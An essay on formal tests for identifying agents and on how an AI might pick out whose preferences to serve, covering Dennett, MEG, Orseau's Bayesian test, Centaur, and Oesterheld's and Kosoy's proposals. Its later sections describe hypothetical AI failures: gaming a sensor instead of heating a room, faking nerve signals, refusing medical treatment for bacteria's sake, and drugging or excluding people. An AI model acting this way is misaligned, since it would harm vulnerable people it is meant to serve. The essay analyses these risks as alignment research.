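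In a Game of Life on a 4 by 4 grid, the researchers looked for the most integrated pattern of 14 cells at each of three steps. The best one scored 54.4, and its cells changed from step to step. When they shifted the starting arrangement down by one cell, the original cells scored only 39.8, while the shifted cells scored 54.4 again. The measure can therefore track a pattern that moves. But these scores are based only on dividing the pattern into single cells, and the researchers call the results inconclusive for structures that matter to agency. They intend the method to find rocks as well as bacteria, and leave perception, action and goals to later tests. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) also allows the patterns to overlap.

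*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) adds a definition of action, but an observer must first choose which patterns count as entities. An entity acts if a different entity could have been in its place, in exactly the same surroundings, and done something different next. If Ana and the filter copy each other, Ana never acts, because the filter's profile determines her next interest, but the pair does act, because nothing outside it determines what it does next.

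### When the observer draws the edge

MEG, empowerment and the Bayesian comparison by Orseau and colleagues can't count agents, because the observer has to specify a system's inputs and outputs first. An observer could test Ana, the phone and the pair separately and get three results, but these methods have no rule for which of the three systems to count.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment also changes the results. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that shrink the image on a video game screen before choosing an action. An observer can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program behaves the same and earns the same average reward either way, but the best possible policy and its value may differ.

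The same thing can happen with Ana's phone. Suppose half of the stories matter to her and half are junk. She gains 3 points for reading a story that matters, loses 1 for reading junk and gets 0 for ignoring a story. The phone hides the details that would let her tell them apart, so she reads everything.

| | Phone outside the agent | Phone inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Stories that all look alike | Two distinguishable kinds of story |
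| Best policy | Read everything | Read only the stories that matter |
| Best average score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Actual average score | 1 | 1 |
| MEG (nats per story) | 0.69 | 0.11 |

If the phone is outside the agent, Ana does as well as anyone could and gets the highest possible MEG score. Counting the phone as part of the agent means that the agent wastes information it has already received. The phone's fault causes this waste, but an observer could mistake it for Ana's lack of interest in the news.

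### Ana and her phone, test by test

| Test | Agents found | Where the edge falls |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring rule, filter trained on screen time | Two | Between Ana and the filter |
| Colouring rule, filter trained on Ana's goal | One | Around Ana and the filter |
| Simplified causal models | Two in detail; also one group if they coordinate | Depends on the level of detail |
| Individuality | No fixed number | Around Ana, the pair or both |
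| Markov blankets | No fixed number | Possible at the screen, the antenna and elsewhere |
| Self-maintenance | Ana, and perhaps many of her cells | Around her body and each cell |
| Exclusion | A core in Ana's brain, and perhaps separate parts of the phone | Inside her head |
| Integrated patterns | No fixed number | Moves with the pattern |
| Bayesian comparison, MEG and empowerment | Can't count | Wherever the observer puts it |

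Many of these answers are compatible, because Ana can be an agent and also part of a larger one. But under exclusion, if one system is an agent, no other system that overlaps it can be. If exclusion is right, a firm and its employees can't all be agents, and neither can a body and its cells.

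## Would a far more capable predictor see people as mechanisms?

An observer who watches Ana choose her news can probably predict her better by supposing that she wants something than by describing a mechanism. But that observer can't follow the particles in her brain. An observer who could might reach a different verdict on Ana if the test depends on which description predicts better.

### Physicists from Mars

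The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett. In Dennett's version, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Martian physicists can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They predict the closing level of the Dow Jones share index days ahead without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If they are right to leave out beliefs and desires, people have beliefs only from the viewpoint of observers with human limitations.

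Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements by other brokers would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed more than a convenient way of talking, because the pattern is a fact about the market.

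Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human, who hears her, predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn of the journey to predict the same, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away, so the human's success without these calculations looks like magic to it.

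The contest proves less than it seems to, because the Martian's trouble has nothing to do with minds. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, part of a paper by Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley, points out that a rock would baffle this Martian just as much. A human sees that nothing on a slope could stop the rock and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian has to simulate every bounce because it can't reason backwards from where things end up.

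*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) argues from the example of a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a mind. She studies a blob on a floor below two chutes, 10 cm apart. A ball drops from one of the chutes within five seconds, and in over 90% of trials the blob is under that chute by the five-second mark. If the blob never moves faster than 2 cm per second, then at three seconds it must be within 4 cm of its destination, which puts it at least 1 cm past the midline. She can therefore usually predict which side it is on at three seconds from where it will be at five. When she also considers what information could have reached the blob, she has to ask what its movements would achieve in a world that may differ from the real one. That imagined world works like a belief, and what the movements would achieve in it works like a goal.

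This explains why an observer with limited knowledge would arrive at something like beliefs and goals. It doesn't settle the case of the Martians, who know the blob's insides and can use them to predict what it will do.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a better answer. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if one lists every dot. If the dots form bars with a little noise, "ten black, ten white, repeat" plus a list of exceptions is shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. The bars are therefore still a real pattern even if a Martian can list all 900 dots without effort.

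By this standard, several patterns can be real at once. One observer may see bars and noise where another finds a further pattern in the noise, and both can make money by betting on the next dot. Orseau and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this, because it treats "agent" and "device" as competing hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one.

### Charging for length and for time

A very capable observer could consider every device that a computer can simulate. Orseau and colleagues discuss two ways to weight these devices. One, the *Solomonoff prior*, gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If some program predicts a system well, the weighted mixture of all the programs soon predicts it almost as well.

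This prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so the devices include programs that plan. One of them is an interpreter, a program that takes a description of any agent and does what that agent would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, an observer can rewrite any agent as a device for c extra bits. The device mixture is therefore never less than 2^−c times the agent mixture:

M_d ≥ 2^−c × M_g

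Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

P(device | record) = M_d ÷ (M_d + M_g) ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + 2^c)

If the interpreter is 10 bits long, the probability that Ana is a device can never fall below 1/1,025, however long she pursues her goals. But a working planner would be much longer, and at 1,000 bits the minimum is about 10^−301. The interpreter therefore limits the evidence for agency that anyone can collect to its own length, c bits, but it doesn't make people count as devices. The value of c depends on the programming language the observer happens to use.

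The *speed prior*, from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, also penalises programs that take a long time to run. In a simple version, each doubling of the running time adds the same penalty as one more bit of program length. A planner that needs a trillion steps then has a penalty of about 40 extra bits when treated as a device. The same planning adds no penalty in the agent mixture, because the formula penalises an agent only for the length of its goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent.

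Suppose a 12-bit rule predicts everything a rock does and takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) steps to run. Describing the rock as a device takes 22 bits, 12 for the rule and 10 for its running time. Describing it as an agent whose goal is to obey that rule takes 12 bits. If neither description allows for mistakes, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the rock is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for goals, from ℓ bits to 2ℓ. The agent's total penalty is then 24 bits, and the odds are 4 to 1 for the device. But if the observer watches for a thousand times as long, the running time rises to about 2²⁰ steps and the device's total penalty rises to 32 bits, so the odds again favor the agent, by 256 to 1. It would make more sense to penalize agents for their planning time too.

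### A hundredth of a nat at a time

A more capable observer can also build a better model of Ana as a device. Suppose a flexible device model predicts her better than the observer's rational-agent model by 0.01 nats per action. On a typical action, the device model gives what she does a probability only 1% higher, such as 0.808 instead of 0.800. After 10,000 actions the gap is 100 nats, and with equal priors the odds that Ana is a device are e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, to 1.

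A shorter description gives the agent model a fixed head start, assumed to be 50 nats (about 72 bits) in the table.

| Actions observed | Accumulated misfit (nats) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Agent, by e⁴⁰ to 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 | Even |
| 10,000 | 100 | Device, by e⁵⁰ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Device, by e⁹⁵⁰ to 1 |

A test could classify Ana as an agent with near certainty after a month and as a device with near certainty after a year, even though Ana hasn't changed.

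Ordinary tiredness could produce a misfit this large. Suppose Ana always chooses between two options and makes mistakes 5% of the time in the morning and 13% in the evening, with equally many choices in each. Each agent in Orseau and colleagues' test has only one error rate, so the best of them errs 9% of the time and has an average log loss of 0.3025 nats. A device model with the same best choices but two error rates has a lower loss, 0.2925 nats. The device model wins because its error rates reflect Ana's tiredness, even though she pursues her goal all day.

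Adding agents with two error rates removes the gap, though learning the second rate takes about 4 nats in total. In general, more data and a better predictor can reverse the verdict on whether a person is an agent, unless the class of agents includes the kinds of mistake people make. Tiredness is easy to include, but an observer would also have to allow for forgetting, habit and wishful thinking, without allowing so much that the agent model fits anything.

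The size of the odds is also misleading. Guessing would give a log loss of 0.6931 nats per choice. A model using Ana's goal and a single error rate reduces that loss by 0.39 nats, and the device model reduces it by 0.40. Nearly everything predictable about her choices comes from the goal, yet the Bayesian comparison would eventually assign near certainty to her being a device. MEG compares the goal with chance, so it would stay at 0.39 however good the device model became.

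### Is it worth paying for accuracy?

The gap between simple and flexible models of real people is much larger than 0.01 nats. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. For people it had not been trained on, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. The average gap was 0.13 nats. At that rate, 100 responses would give odds of about 440,000 to 1 in Centaur's favour.

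This result shows how far a flexible predictor can outdo the compact models psychologists write down. It isn't quite a comparison of agent models with device models, because some of the cognitive models describe how people categorize things rather than what they want, and Centaur may represent goals internally.

Centaur's accuracy requires a very long description. Its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, contains about 70 billion numbers, which Binz and colleagues stored at four bits each, or 280 billion bits. Centaur's better predictions save 0.13 nats per response, so it would take about 1.5 trillion responses to offset that length. Over all the choices in the training data, they would save only about two million bits. On this crude count, the cognitive models give a much shorter total description of model and data together.

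However, an AI that already used Llama for other purposes would need to count only the roughly 105 million numbers that training on human choices added. At 16 bits each, these numbers would save as many bits as they take up after about nine billion responses, roughly one from every person alive. The shorter description therefore has the advantage when an observer studies one person from scratch, but may lose it when the observer predicts everyone.

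A compact model can sometimes be revised to predict about as well as Centaur. In one experiment, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. A simple model assumed that they went by the number of good ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model missed, and found that people sometimes followed the reliable expert against the majority. Once they changed the simple model to combine both considerations, it fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. This is the same kind of fix as the one for Ana's tiredness, on a larger scale, and it still assumes that people are trying to pick the better product.

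Dennett also points to the amount of computation that prediction requires. In the Game of Life, someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its moves by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out a good chess move. Dennett grants that physical predictions are more accurate but thinks they usually take more computation than an observer can manage. This gives people a good reason to think in terms of goals, as it does an AI that must predict billions of people at once. The argument doesn't apply to Nozick's Martians, who by assumption can do the full calculation.

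### Predicting people in new conditions

A model can predict a person's choices well by repeating the previous one. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines for 100 turns, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. If she switches once, the rule "she will do what she did last time" is right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But a simulated player who followed that rule would never switch.

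Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. In a task like this, it predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than plain Llama did. But when Centaur had to produce a series of choices by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

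Other results favour Centaur. Binz and colleagues tested it on a game with three options, after training it on data that included similar games with two. Its loss was 0.42 nats per choice. The specialised cognitive model's loss was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing. So a model that psychologists designed around how people pursue rewards doesn't automatically generalise better than a flexible one.

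Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* why knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is for patients to recover. It has exact figures for how well each treatment has worked so far. Then it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

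| What the AI might believe | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Another world model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both world models agree with everything the AI has seen, so an observer who knows only its past behaviour and results can't tell which treatment it will choose. Martians would have to look inside the AI to find out, however much computing power they had.

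Bellot and colleagues also calculate when an observer can rule a choice out. In this example, the AI must prefer B if

P(level present and B works) + P(level present and A fails) − 1 > 0

where both probabilities come from the earlier patients. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so A remains possible. If 90% of the earlier patients had had that blood pressure, and B had always worked for them while A had always failed, the sum would be 0.8 and the observer could be sure. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no choice can be ruled out.

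The same problem arises with people. A man's wish to get well doesn't determine which treatment he will choose, because his choice also depends on what he thinks each treatment does. Still, no one can predict what he will do in a situation he has never faced from a bare list of his past responses. Bellot and colleagues can narrow down what a system will do only because they assume that it competently pursues a known goal. They show that this assumption can be relaxed, for instance to allow for a system that ignores small differences in utility, but the predictions are then weaker.

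### Tests that don't depend on the predictor

Kenton and colleagues' causal test avoids much of the problem because it doesn't compare predictions. If a Martian moves the cheese and lets the mouse learn, the mouse changes its policy, just as it would for a human experimenter. The result still depends on the choice of variables, as Abel and colleagues point out, but not on the observer's computing power.

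The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests another criterion in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. For Bennett, talk of goals is justified when it groups these actions together and no single chemical explanation covers exactly the same group. A Martian would presumably find many mechanisms behind a person's search for lunch, and only one behind a thermostat's heating. The criterion therefore gives the right verdict on both, however intelligent the Martian is. But it also implies, oddly, that if biologists discovered a single brain circuit behind everything a mouse does to get food, the mouse would no longer count as wanting food.

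### What language models represent

Language models offer some evidence of what capable predictors do. Their basic training rewards them only for predicting text and doesn't require them to represent anyone's beliefs.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama models and a Qwen model on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. A character doesn't always see what the other does, so their beliefs can differ from the facts. The researchers copied internal activity from a model reading one story into the same model reading another, and checked how its answer changed.

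In one test, the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the other story. Copying activity from late in the model's processing of the other story into the original changed the answer to "tea". Copying it from an earlier stage changed the answer to "beer", the other drink in the original story. At that stage, the model had apparently stored the place in the story of the drink to look up, but not yet the drink itself. When a story stated that one character could see the other, the model used another marker to update the observer's beliefs with what the observed character had done. This is good evidence that the models keep track of who believes what, at least in simple stories that they answer correctly.

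Such representations can be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who found that two smaller models represent what a character believes separately from what the reader knows. Altering these representations changed the models' answers, even on tasks the researchers had not used to find the representations. But the representations of characters' beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while those of the reader's knowledge were fairly stable. The review also notes that models that correctly state what someone believes don't always act accordingly.

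*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models connect reasoning about other people's minds with working out what speakers mean. This suggests they use such reasoning for ordinary language, not only for puzzles about beliefs.

These findings support Dennett's expectation that a good predictor of people will find the pattern of beliefs useful. They don't show what a Martian would do, because the models learned from text written by people who already describe one another as having beliefs and goals. The story experiments also concern beliefs much more than goals. A harder test would be to train a predictor only on recordings of how people move, with no language, and then check whether its internal states represent what those people believe and want.

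## What happens when an AI uses one of these tests to find people?

If an AI uses a test of agency to find people, the result determines whose wishes the AI will take into account. Caspar Oesterheld and Vanessa Kosoy have each proposed a formal way to make that choice. Oesterheld counts every object in the world and relies on most of them having no wishes. Kosoy's AI would search for the people who created it.

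### Giving every object a say

Oesterheld works with cellular automata, where an object, or *structure*, is any finite set of cells and their states. A 4 by 4 grid contains 65,535 structures at every time step. For each one, the AI considers every utility function u that ranks complete histories of the world, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that u is the structure's goal. The prior is higher for goals with shorter descriptions. The likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure here.

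Suppose a region can hold 1,000 different patterns. If ten of them serve goal A equally well, someone pursuing A would pick each with probability 1/10. If 500 serve goal B equally well, someone pursuing B would pick each with probability 1/500. A particular pattern that serves both goals is therefore 50 times as likely to appear if the goal is A than if it is B. For the same reason, if an object increases entropy, that is hardly any evidence that doing so is its goal, since almost anything else in its place would increase it too.

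A structure's welfare is the average value that the utility functions assign to the actual history, weighted by these probabilities. The AI adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step and prefers the history with the highest total. A stone should have almost no influence, because its most probable utility function is constant, assigning every history the same value.

This may not work. The hypothesis that the stone doesn't care about anything gives each of the 1,000 patterns a probability of 1/1,000. The goal "be exactly this pattern" gives the stone's pattern a probability of 1, but picking out one pattern in 1,000 adds about ten bits to the goal's description, which divides its prior by about 1,000. The two hypotheses end up about equally likely, so the stone's supposed preference for staying as it is gets substantial weight. Oesterheld anticipates this kind of problem, warning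 that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

Another difficulty is that Oesterheld equates a structure's goal with the purpose for which someone would have chosen it. This works for a hammer, but it would treat the fact that a woman's body is well adapted to bearing children as some evidence that she wants children.

Oesterheld lists further weaknesses. No computer could carry out the full calculation, which would also need information about every particle. Someone would have to decide what counts as a rational choice. The infinite sums may have no definite value. Doubling a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but gives them twice the weight in the total.

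In the follow-up, *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models*, Oesterheld (2018) turns from preferences to happiness, measured by how far a being believes its preferences are fulfilled. For the blogger niplav (2023), determining which physical structures have preferences is still a problem for preference utilitarianism.

### Finding whoever built the AI

Kosoy's protocol is called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would take five steps:

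1. Work out which programs the universe is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with the sum 7 × 9. If nothing in the physical world depends on whether the answer is 63 or 42, nothing is calculating it. A person counts as a very long program.
2. Use Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence to find which of these programs are agents and what they want.
3. Keep only the *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. They include the engineer who switched it on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.
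4. Decide which precursors are human, using their level of intelligence, their computing resources and a rough model of the human brain. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, reject the whole hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation that someone has set up to mislead the AI.
5. Combine the utility functions of the human precursors and act on the result.

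Kosoy had no concrete plan for the fourth step, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. The third step can also fail. If a hypothesis implies that the engineer builds the AI, then supposing she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy points out that once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions require.

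A newer version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), identifies one *user*, the person the AI is supposed to serve. The AI starts running in a room with the user, who can read everything it prints and whom it can watch through a camera. At that point, no other agent has such a short, tight causal loop with the AI. For example, if the AI prints one of eight words at random, the user's observations carry 3 bits of information about its choice, while those of someone in another building carry none. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

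The method assumes no other agent is in the room. Otherwise, Kosoy warns, the result could be an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which an experiment merges a scientist with a housefly. The boundary of the user is also unclear. Her inputs and outputs might be the light on her retinas and the contractions of her muscles, or voltages at the edge of her brain. If sensors on her muscles send signals to the AI, it might learn to track the sensors instead of the muscles. Kosoy expects the mathematics to identify the right boundary but doesn't know where that boundary would be for humans.

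For several years the protocol also had a serious flaw, because its underlying framework didn't let an agent object to a computation being run. If a user were horrified by a simulation of someone in agony, the AI would have ignored the user's horror. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which introduced the framework, Kosoy called this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the restriction in April 2025.

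The protocol, now called Computational Superimitation, was still informal in 2023. Kosoy planned to finish the underlying theory of agents, prove results about toy versions of the protocol, and then gradually make the assumptions more realistic. Progress depends on a few researchers. A mentorship programme that Kosoy planned for 2025 didn't go ahead because it lacked funding.

### Whom would each test miss?

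Neither proposal has reached the stage of picking out a real person, but the tests' verdicts on simpler systems suggest which mistakes to expect.

| Test | People it could miss | Things it could mistake for people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison | People whose behaviour fits a short rule | AI systems, thermostats |
| Causal experiments | People who are asleep, paralysed or unable to remember the change | Firms, evolving species |
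| MEG | People who make serious mistakes or can't affect what they care about | AI systems, thermostats |
| Optimisation power | People with little power | Anything with large effects that fit some ranking |
| Markov blankets | Possibly anyone with a memory, on the strict definition | Stones, empty patches of fluid |
| Self-maintenance | Few living people | Bacteria, a person's own cells |
| Empowerment | Prisoners, paralysed people | Any machine with many possible actions |

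Causal experiments can miss a sleeping woman because she doesn't adapt to subtle changes during the night. Watching her for a week would solve this, but longer experiments also give other things time to adapt. Bacteria can evolve noticeably within weeks, so the AI might start to count whole strains as people.

A newborn baby can do very little and has to learn what each action achieves, so a short experiment could easily fail to identify it as an agent. A man with dementia may look for his keys in the drawer where he kept them thirty years ago. He plainly wants his keys, but he fails the test of adaptation because, when someone tells him they are now on a hook, he forgets and goes back to the drawer.

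Powerful people score higher on measures of optimisation. Suppose a billionaire regularly achieves outcomes in the best millionth of those possible, which is about 20 bits, and a farm labourer achieves outcomes in the best quarter, which is 2 bits. An AI that weighted preferences by these scores would give the billionaire's preferences ten times as much weight. Its help would then make the billionaire more powerful, so the gap would be wider at the next measurement. A simple threshold would stop the gap from growing, but a threshold of 5 bits would exclude the labourer.

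The self-maintenance test correctly includes babies, sleepers and people with dementia, since their bodies all regulate themselves, but it also includes much else, such as bacteria. An AI doctor that gave weight to every bacterium's interests might refuse to treat pneumonia, because antibiotics would kill billions of agents to save one patient. The test excludes ordinary software, which helps if the AI is looking only for human beings, but it might also exclude a human mind copied onto a computer.

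### Three kinds of mistake

Suppose an AI decides whether to heat a room in a care home overnight. Rosa, who has dementia, is asleep there, and warmth is worth 5 points to her. Saving fuel is worth 1 point to the night nurse, whose bonus depends on it. Six running copies of a budget management program also act as if they want to save fuel.

| Whom the AI counts | Heating on | Heating off | Choice |
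|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and the nurse | 5 | 1 | On |
| The nurse only | 0 | 1 | Off |
| Rosa, the nurse and six programs | 5 | 7 | Off |

In the second row, the AI fails to recognize Rosa as a person and treats her as part of the building. It therefore protects her only as far as someone it does count as a person cares about her. That would help most babies, whose parents love them, but not a man everybody has forgotten. The mistake is also hard to correct, because if Rosa wakes up and complains, the AI has no reason to treat the noise as an objection.

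The third row contains false persons. A single false person would have done no harm here, because Rosa would still have outweighed the nurse and one program by 5 to 2. The harm depends on how many false persons there are and how much their supposed wishes conflict with those of real people. The people the AI does count can at least object, and it has a reason to listen to them.

The last mistake is to find Rosa but draw her boundary in the wrong place. If the AI treats Rosa and the temperature sensor beside her bed as one agent, it may conclude that the agent wants the sensor to read 21 °C. It could then warm the sensor with a small lamp and leave the room cold. The boundary could also be too small. If the agent is only a core inside Rosa's brain, as integrated information theory might imply, her skin is part of the surroundings. An AI that served the core might find it easier to send false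 signals of warmth along her nerves than to heat the room.

### Passing and failing on purpose

If passing the test earns a share of the AI's help, people will build things that pass. The company that sells the budget program could run sixty copies instead of six. If the AI counted identical copies as one agent, the company could give each copy slightly different goals. A rule that also merged agents with similar goals would risk merging real people who happen to want the same thing, just as Kenton and colleagues' colouring rule merges a human with a helpful robot. The AI also can't tell from behaviour alone whether a program has a goal of its own or is following its owner's hidden instructions.

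Someone could also make people fail these tests. A government that didn't want its prisoners to count as agents could sedate them, which would make them fail a test of adaptation, or lock them in bare cells, which would lower their empowerment.

Oesterheld's total includes every structure that ever exists, and the AI's choices affect which ones do. If the AI could fill a warehouse with a million tiny patterns whose wishes were already satisfied, at 0.001 points each, they would add 1,000 points to the total, far more than it could gain by keeping Rosa warm for a night. An AI that averaged over agents instead would have a reason to get rid of people who are hard to please, or to drug them until they no longer passed the test.

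Kosoy deals with part of this by having the AI serve the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing her wishes afterwards. She could still change her mind to some extent, because the AI would in principle work from her whole policy, including how she would respond to news she hasn't yet heard. But people born later would have no say, and their interests would count only as far as the user cared about them.

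### Pointing to people without a general test

Programmers could instead show the AI thousands of labelled examples of people, including babies, sleepers and people with dementia, without needing a theory of what they have in common. But nobody would know exactly what rule the AI had learned. The rule might count lifelike statues as people, or it might amount to "whatever the labellers would call a person", which someone could satisfy by deceiving the labellers. And if the AI later reorganised its world model, the label might no longer refer to anything, as with the diamonds.

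A biological definition, such as "living human body", would also identify Rosa while she was asleep, and a budget program couldn't pass by imitating her behaviour. The definition has to require a whole body, because human cells in a laboratory dish also contain human DNA. Biology doesn't settle when a body starts or stops being a person, so someone would have to decide about embryos and brain death. The definition also excludes everyone who isn't human. If chimpanzees or some future AI systems deserve consideration, they would get it only through people who cared about them. The definition also relies on concepts such as cells, which the programmers would first have to find in the AI's model.

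The third option is to identify people by their causal history. Kosoy's protocols do this in part, although they also use a test of agency to find the candidates. The tight loop between the AI and its user is difficult to fake from a distance, but it picks out whoever is in the room with the AI. The earlier search for precursors includes more people, but it could leave out a farmer in a remote village who had no way to stop the AI from being built. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open how to handle groups of users, but speculatively suggests that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. A rule based on descent, such as "anyone with a human mother", would include the farmer and people born later. It would need a few known humans to start from and a reliable way to recognise motherhood in the AI's model.

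All three alternatives only identify the people. An AI that found Rosa by her biology would still have to work out that she wants a warm room, either by inferring her goals from what she does and says or by asking someone who knows her.

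## If the tests agree about ordinary adults, do their other disagreements matter?

Most of the people an AI might overlook are asleep, ill, imprisoned or very young. An AI could start with ordinary adults, and differences between the tests over thermostats and anthills might then never affect what it does. This works only if every test classifies ordinary adults as agents, and if that classification gives the AI most of what it needs.

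### Does an ordinary adult pass?

The table takes an adult who is awake, healthy and free to act.

| Test | Does the adult pass? | Grounds | What researchers tried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison | Probably, unless the device model is very good | Goals predict much everyday behaviour | Paths in a gridworld |
| Causal experiments | Yes | People adapt when someone informs them | Thought experiments |
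| MEG | Yes, for some goals | Some goals predict their choices better than chance | Simulated policies in a small grid |
| Optimisation power | Yes, on some rankings | The definition | Amoebae and flatworms, with a related measure |
| Markov blanket | Doubtful on the strict definition | People have memories | Simulated chemical mixtures |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | Barandiaran and colleagues' own verdict on purposeful movement | A glider in the Game of Life |
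| Empowerment | Yes | People's actions affect what they later see | Simulated agents |
| Exclusion | Only a core in the brain | The theory's rule against overlap | A simulated creature |

The premise that the tests agree about ordinary adults is roughly true, but it rests on definitions and common sense, since none of the experiments in the last column involved people. Kenton and colleagues simply assert that their method reliably classifies humans as agents. That is hard to doubt, and psychologists have struggled to turn people's goal-directed actions into habits, which supports it. But Kenton and colleagues also remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

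Researchers who have human data usually take agency for granted. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The method assumes that travellers pursue what they value, with some noise, so its success doesn't test whether they are agents. But the usual formula for the noise is the one MacDermott and colleagues use for a single decision. A researcher could therefore estimate MEG from data like these by measuring how much better than chance the inferred preferences predict people's choices.

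### The case for leaving the rest open

An AI doesn't need the right answer to a question if every plausible answer leads it to do the same thing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state this condition for AI systems that learn a reward function from data. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) what the AI would do if it adopted R. Ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

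f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, reward functions that fit the data equally well must lead to the same action.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to repair a bridge that 5,000 people cross every day. The people pass nearly all the tests of agency, and whether the traffic lights also pass doesn't affect the decision. Most decisions may be like this. Where a borderline case might matter, the AI can give it a small weight, or leave things as they are until people have decided. Courts protected adults for centuries without settling whether anthills have goals, and legislators extended some protection to animals as opinions changed. The tests don't have to agree about everything to be useful, just as hospitals can treat patients while biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

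This is a good argument as long as the AI knows what the systems that are clearly agents want, the borderline cases matter little in total, and the AI doesn't create new borderline cases faster than people can decide about them.

### Agreeing on the person but not on what she wants

Suppose Nadia is an ordinary adult who smokes. All three tests classify her as an agent. MEG calculated from her purchases suggests that she wants cigarettes. The self-maintenance test suggests that smoking goes against her body's norms, because she needs her lungs to work. If she switches brands after learning that hers no longer contains nicotine, the causal test suggests that she wants nicotine. An AI that relied on MEG might therefore buy her cigarettes, while one that relied on the self-maintenance test might hide them, and one that relied on the causal test might give her nicotine patches.

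Disagreements about where an agent's boundary lies cause similar problems, as in the example of a blind man's cane that Abel and colleagues discuss. An AI that counts the cane as part of the man will probably ask before replacing it, but one that counts it as part of his surroundings may replace it without asking.

An AI might hope to find Nadia's real goal by watching her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy:

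p(R) = π

They assume the AI knows π perfectly, so it can predict what Nadia would do in any situation. It still can't recover R, because many pairs produce the same policy.

| What Nadia wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Health, and some pleasure | Sensibly, except when she craves a cigarette |
| Nothing | She follows her policy whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes whichever action is most rewarding now |
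| Illness and misery | She gets everything backwards |

Observing her in new situations doesn't help, since all four pairs predict the same behaviour there too. Asking her doesn't help either, because what she says is part of her policy. A woman who wanted to be ill and got everything backwards would also say that she wanted to be healthy. If the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

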